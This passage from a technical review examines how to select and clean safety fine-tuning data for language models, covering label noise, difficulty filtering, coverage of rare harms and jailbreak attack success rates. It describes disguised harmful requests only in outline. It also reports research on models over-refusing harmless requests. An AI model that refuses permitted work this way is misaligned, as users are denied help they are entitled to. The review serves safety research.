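$H_w$ is the sum of the vectors the model produces as it processes the preferred response word by word, $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length, because otherwise it tends to be high when the rejected response is long. They then trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

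Pairs of the same type caused the drop in safety. The models became less safe when trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when trained only on pairs in which both responses complied. This is the clearest evidence that apparently uninformative pairs can mislead a model, and it may explain the result with PKU-SafeRLHF. It may not fully explain that result, because the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF did not come from the model in training. Razin and colleagues also ran DPO on human-labeled responses from various other models and saw no drop in refusals.

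### Safe responses of middling quality

Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response, so it can't cause this kind of displacement. A weak example there may be a safe response that isn't very good. An early experiment from Meta suggests such examples make little difference.

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two models against each other. One wrote harmful prompts and the other, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, answered them. In each round, they fine-tuned the answering model on its own best responses. One reward model scored each response for safety and another scored it for helpfulness, and they kept only responses that exceeded a threshold on both. For example, a refusal to write an insulting tweet about a named person scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so the filter rejected it. A response to a question about skipping taxes passed with 0.91 for safety and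 0.85 for helpfulness because it warned that this is illegal and also listed legal ways to save.

Ge and colleagues then varied the safety threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 and the helpfulness threshold from 0 to 0.6. Lowering a threshold admits more examples but reduces their average quality. Performance was best with a safety threshold of 0.8 and a helpfulness threshold of 0.4, and it did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of data. All the differences were small, and Ge and colleagues concluded that the method is not sensitive to the thresholds.

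This is only limited evidence that weak examples are harmless, because the range of thresholds was narrow. Ge and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if it scored below 0.5, so even their loosest safety threshold, 0.4, admitted few unsafe responses by that measure. The experiment compared stricter and looser selections of mostly safe responses, which is quite different from adding pairs in which both responses help the attacker.

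The same reward models both selected the data and graded the results, which could hide problems that the models fail to detect. In the main experiment, training reduced violations by 85% according to the safety reward model, but by 54% according to human annotators. People might therefore notice a difference between thresholds that the scores don't show.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

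Wrong labels are a more obvious way for an example to mislead. Harmlessness preferences contain many doubtful ones, partly because annotators often disagree about which of two poor answers is worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, developed a way to find them in HH. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged the difference between the two responses' scores:

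$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[\,r_m(x, y_w) - r_m(x, y_l)\,\big]$$

Here $r_m(x, y)$ is the score that reward model $m$ gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$. The average $\hat{\mu}$ is the preference strength. A large positive value means the models, on average, score the response the annotator chose well above the one the annotator rejected. A value near zero means they score the two about equally, and a negative value means they score the rejected response higher.

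One pair, in which the preferred response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one provides it, has a strength of 9.16. Another pair, in which someone wants help with a running routine and both responses ask nearly the same question about what kind of running or programme they have in mind, has a strength of 0.0027. About a quarter of the pairs in HH had a negative strength, even though the reward models had trained on those labels.

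To check whether the measure found real errors, Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate part of the dataset. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 makes mistakes and may share some biases with the reward models, but the pattern is too strong to come from chance.

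They then divided the training data into ten bands by strength and trained a new reward model on each.

| Band, from weakest to strongest | Accuracy of a reward model trained on it |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| 20% to 40% | About the same as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing |

For a reward model, the weakest fifth of the pairs harms training by misleading the model, and the next fifth adds almost nothing. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues started with the weakest pairs and gradually added stronger ones, the model needed a substantial amount of good data to overcome the bad. The strongest tenth was not the best group to train on alone, because a model could fit such obvious pairs by learning surface patterns.

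The finding about near-zero pairs may not apply to DPO. A reward model learns little from a pair of almost identical refusals, but a chat model trained on that pair with DPO may become less likely to give either refusal.

### Correcting, softening or deleting a label

Wang, Zheng and colleagues reversed the labels of the misleading pairs in the lowest fifth instead of deleting them. A reward model trained on these pairs with their original labels did worse than guessing, but training on the reversed labels made it useful. The responses themselves were informative, and deleting the pairs would have lost that information.

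Whether to flip a label depends on how likely it is to be wrong. If GPT-4's labels are correct, flipping the 500 lowest-strength pairs would raise their accuracy from 16.4% to 83.6%, while flipping the pairs with strength near zero would lower their accuracy from 54.4% to 45.6%. Flipping therefore makes sense only for pairs on which the scorers are confident and the responses clearly differ.

A gentler option is to soften a label, which tells the model that it is probably but not certainly right. If $z$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, or the difference between two scores in a reward model, the softened loss for a pair is

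$$\ell = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(z) - \alpha\log\sigma(-z)$$

where $\alpha$ is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, which always rewards a larger $z$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is lowest when $\sigma(z) = 0.9$, so the model stops short of complete confidence.

Softening every label by the same amount does little about the wrong ones. A pair with swapped labels at $z = -2$ has a weight of 0.88 in the ordinary update and 0.78 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Softening works better when it targets doubtful pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues applied it only to pairs with negative strength. *When Human Preferences Flip*, a 2025 paper, estimates a separate chance of error for each pair from features such as the length of the responses and how confidently the model tells them apart. Its method alternates between updating these estimates and using them to train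 the language model, so a doubtful pair can count for less without being removed.

In the final comparison, Wang, Zheng and colleagues used their improved reward models to train chat models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well. GPT-4 judged the results on 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. The models did significantly better than the baseline on harmful prompts and improved less on ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the labels for harmful prompts may have been especially noisy. Another change to the loss, which requires a larger difference in score where the preference is strong, may also explain some of the improvement. The results show that correcting doubtful pairs can work, but not whether it works better than deleting them, because none of the four methods compared used deletion.

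Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, did compare the two. They tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data, most of which deleted or flipped the suspect pairs, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the cleaned data. The table shows the average score the model's responses received from a separate reward model, where higher is better. The committee was six public reward models.

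| Treatment | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 6.32 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label: delete | 6.11 | 6.93 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label: flip | 5.77 | 5.75 |
| Most of the committee disagrees: delete | 7.29 | 8.48 |
| Most of the committee disagrees: flip | 7.01 | 3.18 |
| Whole committee disagrees: delete | 6.28 | 3.27 |
| Whole committee disagrees: flip | 6.84 | 3.20 |

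Deleting flagged pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Yeh and Li explain that flipping repairs a pair only if the annotator picked the wrong response. If both responses are harmful, either order is bad. A committee is more likely than a single judge to remove such a pair, because its members tend to split, while a single judge has to pick one response and keeps the pair about half the time. Yeh and Li also read 50 of the pairs that the committee had flagged in a general dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which no label could fix.

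The exception is HH with a unanimous committee, where flipping scored 6.84 and deletion 6.28. This fits the arithmetic above, since unanimous disagreement is the best sign that a label is wrong. But the PKU-SafeRLHF results are a reason for caution. Deleting the pairs that the whole committee rejected roughly halved the score, while deleting a larger group that included all of them gave the best score in the table. It seems unlikely that the data alone caused this, so some of these differences probably reflect unstable training. The test also measured general preference, not attack success.

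A rule can also treat each kind of pair differently. According to *Suan* (2026), the SafeDPO method flips a pair if only the preferred response is unsafe and discards it if both are unsafe. *BSO* (2026) adds that SafeDPO requires a wider margin between the responses when only one is safe. Because SafeDPO flips a pair only when the other response is safe, it avoids the main problem with flipping everything a judge dislikes. However, it needs an accurate safety label for each response, and discarding only the pairs with two unsafe responses would keep the pairs of refusals that caused problems for Razin and colleagues.

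Some examples need a new response, which neither flipping nor deleting them provides. For instance, deleting the noisy refusals from the Tulu 2 data made the model much less safe until the developers added better refusals.

### Pairs that are too difficult for the model

A pair with a correct label and two clearly different responses can still make a model worse. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens when the difference is too subtle for the model to learn.

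To measure difficulty, they split a preference dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO and recorded its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses. Pairs with a high loss are difficult, because training on other pairs does not help the model order them correctly. Different runs of the same model learned the pairs in much the same order, which suggests that difficulty is a stable property.

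They then trained only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. On a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, a Mistral model's win rate rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and a Llama model's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Flipping the labels that a reward model classified as wrong raised the win rates only to 13.1% and 15.9%, and softening all the labels had no consistent effect.

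Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs are not necessarily errors. One of their arguments is weak. They flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of another dataset and found no improvement, but flipping them all would help only if most were wrong. If a third were wrong, flipping would do more harm than good, and deletion could still help. Their reward model experiment is better evidence because they flipped only suspect labels.

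The best share of the data to keep also depended on model size. On a cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs, a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64%, and a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 81%. A pair that harms a small model may therefore be useful to a larger one.

These experiments measured general helpfulness, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. The results may not apply to safety, because the difficult pairs may include the ones a developer most wants the model to learn. Suppose a burglar asks a disguised question, and the two responses differ only in one sentence that explains how to disable an alarm. A small model may be unable to learn from that pair, but a model that never sees such pairs is also unlikely to learn the distinction. A developer who removes them should keep them and score them again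 for each new model. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty scores, the results were worse than with the larger model's own scores.

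## Whether selection scores can tell uninformative examples from rare ones

Most filters give each example a selection score and keep the highest-scoring ones. A question about the noises dinosaurs made scores low because it has nothing to do with harm, but a request for a lock-picking guide disguised as a knitting pattern may score just as low because it looks nothing like an ordinary harmful request. Removing both rids the safety set of an irrelevant question, but may also remove its only example of that disguise.

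### What each kind of score discards

Keyword rules take the least compute. A rule might keep an example only if the response contains a phrase from a list, such as "I can't help". Such a rule discards refusals worded differently, including all those in languages the list doesn't cover.

A judge model handles varied wording better. It scores each example for safety or general quality, but the scores depend on its instructions and on what it already handles well. Judge models often give high scores to long, polished answers, so a blunt refusal of an unusual request can score badly even when it is correct.

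Other scores use signals from the model during training, such as its loss on an example, changes in its confidence, or the gradient (the direction in which the example would push its weights). Many of these scores favour difficult examples, which should help keep rare ones but also lets in garbled text and wrong labels. Keeping easy examples instead, as Gao and colleagues did, risks losing the rare cases.

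Coverage objectives score a whole set, so the value of an example depends on what the set already contains. For example, the twentieth knitting-pattern request adds much less than the first. A simple version groups similar examples and takes one from each group. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* takes a related approach, with a score that can rank a safety feature highly even if it is rare. However, coverage alone also keeps junk, since a garbled prompt may resemble nothing else in the set.

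### Fifty examples among ten thousand

Suppose a developer has 10,000 safety examples, including 50 about tampering with gas meters, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the gas-meter examples score like the rest, about five will remain. But the judge may lack information about gas meters and score those examples lower. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for the gas-meter examples as for the rest.

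| Average score of the gas-meter examples | Expected survivors out of 50 | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rest | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 1.9 | 15% |
| One standard deviation lower | 0.6 | 57% |

Choosing 1,000 examples at random would give the same result as the first row. A moderate bias in the scores is therefore enough to make a filter much worse than chance at keeping examples of this harm, even if it selects better among the other 9,950.

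Now suppose the developer keeps the top 10% of each category. Five gas-meter examples remain however low the category scores, and they displace at most five others. For this to work, the developer has to apply the quota before the overall cut. STAR-1 applied its balancing rule after scoring, when some categories already had few examples left.

Five examples may still be too few. If each of 20 categories got an equal share, the developer would keep all 50 examples, including any duplicates and mislabeled ones. A quota also protects only the categories someone has named. If the user pretends to be a safety inspector in three of the 50 requests, the top five may include none of those three.

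### 700 examples from the refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) built a score from the internal states of reasoning models by training a probe, a small linear classifier that estimates how likely a model is to refuse. They trained it on only 256 examples, and it was right more than 95% of the time in validation.

They then applied the probe throughout the model's chain of thought. In poorly protected models, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request and levelled off at a plateau. It then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, a drop that Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. They score each training example by the size of the drop:

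$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

Here $I$ is the estimated probability of refusal at the plateau and $I'$ is the estimate just before the answer. They selected the examples with the largest drops from $I$ to $I'$, on the theory that the model already detects that these requests are harmful and training only has to make it refuse them.

The method kept 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples. A keyword rule that looked for unsafe cases kept 21,566, and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, kept 5,616. The table gives attack success rates in percent for two models that imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. JailbreakBench contains direct requests, and the WildJailbreak test contains disguised ones.

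| Training set | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Keyword rule, 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| LlamaGuard, 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Refusal cliff, 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The 700 examples gave most of the benefit with a small fraction of the training. They also did less damage to general reasoning. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 for the full set. Across the four columns, the average attack success rate was 5.0% with 700 examples and 1.6% with the full set, so Yin and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the safety of the two sets comparable.

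The comparison doesn't include a random selection of 700 examples. Cao and colleagues found that 500 random examples from a similar pool worked about as well as the whole pool on the attacks they compared. The cliff score may be no better than chance at choosing examples, since the result would look much the same if it had chosen them at random.

The formula can also give a rare example the same low score as an uninformative one, which makes rare examples hard to protect. Suppose a model reliably refuses an ordinary burglary request, with $I = 0.90$ and $I' = 0.88$. The drop is 0.02, and the example is rightly a low priority. If the model fails to recognise the knitting-pattern request as harmful at any point, with $I = 0.10$ and $I' = 0.08$, the drop is again 0.02, although the model badly needs this example. A developer could tell the two apart by checking $I$ as well as the drop.

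### Random samples as a rival

Studies of general fine-tuning data show why selection methods are worth comparing with random selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used a range of published methods to select 10,000 examples from large, varied collections. None consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point, and none did significantly better than five random runs, though five runs may be too few to detect a small advantage. According to *Chasing Random* (2024), methods that do well in one setting often fail in another, and selection often costs more than training on the whole dataset.

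Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested selection at a larger scale, choosing 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million and averaging the results over seven general tasks. Training on the highest-loss examples gave a score of 36.6, compared with 44.5 for a plain random sample. A random sample with equal numbers from each source, as far as supplies allowed, scored 47.5 and beat all but two of the automated methods. But on a second pool, balancing the sources made almost no difference.

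The best method, RDS+, scored 50.9. It compares each candidate with sample queries from the tasks the developer cares about, and takes the closest matches for each task in turn. Its success depends on those queries. On the second pool, RDS+ scored 76.1 with suitable queries but 67.3 with queries from a different test, while a random sample scored 74.6. Ivison and colleagues did not test safety, but this would be a serious weakness there because a developer can't supply sample queries for a disguise nobody has seen.

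Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, offer an explanation for why random samples do so well. They sorted three multiple-choice datasets into clusters and measured how far each selected subset's mix of clusters departed from the full dataset's. Random samples departed least, while subsets chosen by difficulty scores were concentrated in narrower regions. Accuracy tended to fall as the departure grew, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90.

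They then selected one example from each cluster. On a varied collection of 50,000 general examples, a 5% subset chosen this way scored 62.6 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 61.2 for a random 5% and 62.2 for the full collection. The random sample did better on a programming test, scoring 36.5 against 31.8. Choosing the hardest example in each cluster was no better than choosing one at random. *H-MSAE* (2026) supports selection more strongly. Its method, which combines coverage with quality, chose 50,000 of 939,000 examples and beat both a random sample and the full set on average.

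A subset can closely match the pool's overall mix and still leave out a rare harm. Pandia and colleagues measure the difference between the two mixes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 bit for mixes with nothing in common. A subset that omits all 50 gas-meter examples but otherwise matches the pool has a divergence of only about 0.0025 bits, which counts as excellent coverage by this measure.

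To address such gaps, Ayed and Hayou added random examples to the selected ones. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) tests a simpler mixture, half chosen by score and half at random. The mixture beat a set chosen entirely by score in three of five instruction-tuning experiments and lost in the other two.

### Typical examples and quotas in safety data

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compared selection methods with random sampling on safety data. They selected from 2,483 examples released by Bianchi and colleagues, added the selected examples to 20,000 general ones and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives attack success rates in percent on disguised prompts, by number of safety examples.

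| Selection | 100 | 150 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.7 | 27.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Equal numbers from each type of harm | 37.1 | 23.4 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Most typical of each type of harm | 28.6 | 23.9 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Equal numbers, only refusals of harmful requests | 31.4 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

Choosing the most typical examples worked far better than random sampling at 100 examples but worse at 1,000. This is likely because clear, typical cases quickly teach a model to refuse, after which it gains more from the unusual cases that this method leaves out. The result comes from a single selection at each size, so it is only suggestive.

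Using equal numbers of examples from each type of harm helped a little, though usually by no more than the variation between random runs. Results improved further when Pham and colleagues also removed examples that did not show the model refusing a harmful request, such as one that asked it to demonstrate how to cook something. *SPARD* (2026) adds safety examples to protect a model during harmful fine-tuning. Choosing those examples for both relevance and diversity also reduced attack success more than choosing them at random.

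### Five merged preference sets

Merging datasets creates another way to lose rare cases. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) combined five safety preference datasets into a pool of 259,060 pairs. Half came from CValues-English, the largest. Egida, which focuses on disguised requests, supplied 6,410, and Safer-Instruct, which covers hate speech and self-harm, supplied 5,721. A random sample of 30,000 pairs would contain about 740 from Egida and 660 from Safer-Instruct. Selecting by a score that favoured the style of the largest dataset could leave even fewer.

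Their method treats each preference pair as a direction. It runs both responses through the model, averages the internal states over each response and subtracts one average from the other:

$$z = h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)$$

The vector $z$ represents how the preferred response differs from the rejected one. Two pairs whose vectors point in the same direction teach roughly the same distinction, even if their prompts look different.

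Zhang and colleagues find the 50 main directions of variation in CValues-English and call these the anchor. They then find the main directions in each of the other sets and remove whatever the anchor already covers, which leaves residual directions specific to that set. Each pair gets a list of features, $\phi$, that measures how strongly it points along the anchor and residual directions. The length of this list, $q$, measures the strength of the pair's signal. For any two pairs $i$ and $j$, they compute

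$$L_{ij} = q_i q_j k_{ij}, \qquad k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where $k_{ij}$ is close to 1 for similar pairs and close to 0 for different ones, and $w$ sets how quickly it falls. The method looks for a set whose matrix $L$ has a large determinant. With two pairs, the determinant is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - k_{12}^2)$. If the pairs are nearly identical, with $k_{12} = 0.99$, the last factor is about 0.02. If they are quite different, with $k_{12} = 0.1$, it is 0.99. A near-duplicate therefore adds little to the set, however strong its own signal. The method adds one pair at a time, giving 90% of the weight to the gain in the logarithm of the determinant and 10% to $q$.

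Zhang and colleagues selected 30,000 pairs, 11.6% of the total, trained two small models with DPO, and tested them on six benchmarks. The table averages attack success over four (AutoDAN, WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench and HarmBench). Utility is the average score on the other two, which test truthfulness and the handling of toxic language. All figures are percentages.

| Training pairs | Llama 3B, ASR | Llama 3B, utility | Gemma 1B, ASR | Gemma 1B, utility |
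|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| Random 30,000 | 18.9 | 54.1 | 30.8 | 43.5 |
| Judge-scored 30,000 | 17.1 | 54.6 | 32.4 | 43.5 |
| Clustered 30,000 | 10.2 | 57.0 | 25.2 | 48.7 |
| DOG-DPO 30,000 | 3.4 | 57.6 | 22.8 | 47.1 |
| All 259,060 | 2.3 | 60.3 | 25.6 | 45.9 |

On the Llama model, the selected pairs cut attack success to 3.4%, compared with 18.9% for a random set of the same size. Both sets gave the model the same amount of training, so the choice of pairs probably explains most of the difference, although the training used a single random seed. The lower attack success did not come from refusing everything, since the model trained on the selected pairs refused 15.7% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 16.0% for the random set.

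On Llama, the full set kept a small advantage over the selected pairs in both safety and utility. Most of the utility gap came from truthfulness (63.8% versus 58.9%). But training on the full set also involved more than eight times as many updates. On Gemma, the selected pairs beat the full set on both averages, and simple clustering gave the best utility.

Scoring pairs one at a time did much worse. When Zhang and colleagues ranked them by $q$ alone, attack success rose from 2.9% to 21.4% on AutoDAN and from 10.5% to 25.5% on WildJailbreak. Selecting safety data by a general quality score can also work worse than selecting it at random. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Zhang and colleagues used DEITA, in which a judge model scores quality and complexity. Attack success was 24.4% on AutoDAN and 21.0% on WildJailbreak with DEITA's selection, compared with 6.5% and 7.0% with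 a random sample.

DOG-DPO protects small datasets better than it protects rare examples within them. To avoid selecting noise, it reduces the residual features of any pair that is unusual for its own dataset. A harmful request in Egida that is disguised in a new way could therefore be given less weight for the same reason as a corrupted response.

### Selecting for usefulness

A filter meant to make a model more useful can also change its safety. Zeng, Yang and Yang (*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on parts of a general pool of about 300,000 examples, which included some safety data. Their selectors scored examples during training and kept 10% of the pool by token count. One favoured high loss, another high quality and a third diversity. All runs used the same training settings.

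| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals and safety wording, relative to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | – |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 1.25 |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 1.47 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 1.03 |
| Quality, with the mix held steady | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 1.05 |

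The models trained on the loss and quality selectors' choices differed by less than one point on the task score but by more than eight points in how often they refused harmful requests. A developer who looked only at usefulness would have missed the difference in refusals. The quality selector chose 47% more examples with refusals or safety wording than expected from the pool's mix, and its model refused more requests of both kinds.

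Zeng and colleagues argue that the mix of selected data predicts the direction of such changes. The loss selector doesn't fit that view well, because it also chose more examples with refusals or safety wording than expected, yet its model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. The selector may have favoured ambiguous cases that taught the model the wrong boundary between the two. Under the paper's definition of overall behavioural change, the reported totals are also less than one standard deviation of the variation between random runs, which casts doubt on the claim of large, reliable shifts.

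Their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, subtracts a penalty when the selected set's mix of refusals, answer lengths and other traits departs from the pool's. This kept nearly all of the quality selector's task score and brought refusals close to the random baseline. Like a quota, it works only for traits that someone has labeled. It also preserves the pool's proportions, so a harm that is rare in the pool stays rare in the selected set.

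### Safety by type of harm and language

Very few studies filter a safety set and then report attack success by type of harm or language. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because the average attack success rate can fall while protection against one type of harm disappears.

The closest results concern harms that were already scarce in the training data. Kumar and colleagues grouped the categories that each made up less than 5% of their training prompts. Together, these accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. Their method, which reorders the training data without filtering it, cut harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% in these categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. The scarce categories remained less safe, but both rates fell by about three quarters, so some of the protection probably carried over from common harms to rare ones.

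*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) gives a less encouraging example. It compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after safety training with reinforcement learning. Resistance to attack improved most for harassment and misinformation. For cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons, an attacker could get more harmful output from the safety-trained model than from the original with the same amount of compute. The paper suggests uneven safety data as the likely cause, since some types of harm have over three times as many examples as others, but it did not test this by varying the data.

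A developer can at least examine what a filter removes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which filters general fine-tuning data, releases material that pairs each removed example with its nearest neighbour in a labelled safety dataset, so readers can see which kinds of harm the removed examples most resemble. The same check on a safety set would show whether a category had lost far more than its share of examples.

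The labels need checking too. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) studies a filter for images of people in construction robotics and finds that it selectively rejected one group of poses. But noise in the pose labels undermined the simplest version of the audit, so the finding needed support from other measurements. The problem is worse when a category is very small. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,950 examples as gas-meter tampering, it adds about 100 false cases to the 50 real ones, and about two thirds of the examples with that label are wrong. A person would have to read all 150 to know what the filter had removed.

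## How set size and composition affect refusals of harmless requests

Critics of large safety sets argue that more safety data makes a model refuse too many harmless requests, as Bianchi and colleagues found with 2,000 examples. Defenders of large sets attribute those refusals to the shortage of harmless requests that looked harmful in that data. The much larger WildJailbreak set has many such requests, and models trained on all parts of it refused few harmless disguised prompts.

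Adding safety data usually changes the training mixture too, so it is hard to tell whether over-refusal comes from the number of refusals or their share of the mix. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* increased the harmful requests in its training data from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data fixed, so general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. Either change could be responsible, and the test had only 34 harmless prompts.

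### Why refusals spread to similar requests

Training a model to respond in a certain way to one prompt also makes that response more likely for other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that the increase is roughly proportional to how similarly the model processes the two prompts. A refusal learned from "How do I blow up a house?" can therefore spread to a question about blowing up a balloon. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model for safety, its probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

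The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reused the data from Bianchi and colleagues and split each response into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the explanation after it. It trained models on 1,024 general instructions and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples, whose responses contained the stock refusal, the explanation or both. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused on XSTest and a similar test combined.

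| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54 | 60 | 35 |
| 512 | 68 | 63 | 29 |
| 1,024 | 75 | 64 | 33 |
| 2,048 | 82 | 66 | 34 |

Over-refusal rose steeply with set size when models were trained only on stock refusals, as the critics would expect. It did not change when they were trained only on explanations, even with eight times as much data. All of these models complied with 6% or less of the direct harmful requests, so the lower over-refusal came with little loss of safety.

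Results for the other three models in Kim and Kim fit the critics' view somewhat better. Their over-refusal rose by 9 to 15 percentage points even with explanations alone, though it stayed well below the rates for the other two formats. The general data stayed at 1,024 examples, so safety data grew from 20% of the mix to 67%, which may account for some of the rise.

These results are another reason not to filter by refusal phrases. A filter that keeps only responses containing "I can't help" would discard the explanations that caused the least over-refusal and keep the stock phrases that caused the most.

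### How Less is Safer selects its examples

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* introduces Less is Safer (LIS), a set of 2,400 examples. Half are harmful requests selected from TRIDENT-Edge, Wu and colleagues' set of disguised requests. The other half are harmless borderline prompts with helpful answers.

To select the harmful requests, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as biological weapons. They scored every feature $j$ by how much more often safety prompts activate it than general ones do:

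$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

Here $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ is the share of safety prompts that activate the feature, and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ is the same share for prompts in Alpaca, a general instruction set. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Any feature with a positive score counts as a safety feature.

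The score uses log-odds so that rare features can rank highly. A feature activated by 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts scores about 3.0, while one activated by 60% and 40% scores only 0.8. This matters little in practice, because the selector uses the size of the score only to break ties. The next step protects rare features instead, by giving every safety feature equal weight.

The selector builds the set one prompt at a time, always choosing

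$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}$$

where $\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety features that prompt $x$ activates and no chosen prompt has yet activated, and $|x|$ is its length in words. If a 20-word prompt would add 30 features and a 200-word prompt would add 100, the selector takes the shorter one, because 1.5 features per word beats 0.5. In the real data, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th. A 212-word prompt that kept returning to the same justification of violent protests ranked last.

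Dividing by prompt length stops the selector from filling the set with long prompts, which activate more features because they contain more words. But many disguises need a long story or role-play, so this rule may discard some that a safety set most needs.

The researchers built the borderline half from prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote each prompt to look more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged it, then checked that it was still harmless. A typical result might ask how to clean up spilled alcohol in a bar without anyone noticing. Gemini also wrote an answer to each prompt that helped with the harmless part and avoided or warned about any real risk. A professional annotator accepted 91% of 200 sampled prompts.

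### Selected, random and full sets

The researchers compared LIS with TRIDENT-Edge, its companion set TRIDENT-Core, and WildJailbreak. They trained two models on each full set and on a random 2,400 examples from it, using the same settings throughout. The models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with no safety training and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5.

In the table, safety is the average percentage of safe responses over six sets of harmful prompts, and over-refusal is the average over five tests. F1 combines safety, $S$, with the percentage of harmless prompts the model answers, $A$:

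$$F_1 = \frac{2SA}{S+A}$$

| Training set | Llama safety | Llama over-refusal | Llama F1 | Qwen safety | Qwen over-refusal | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 | 95.6 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 15.9 | 87.1 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 97.7 | 52.1 | 64.3 | 94.9 | 35.4 | 76.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 98.0 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 97.3 | 40.4 | 74.0 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 96.9 | 47.8 | 67.8 | 95.8 | 35.3 | 77.3 |
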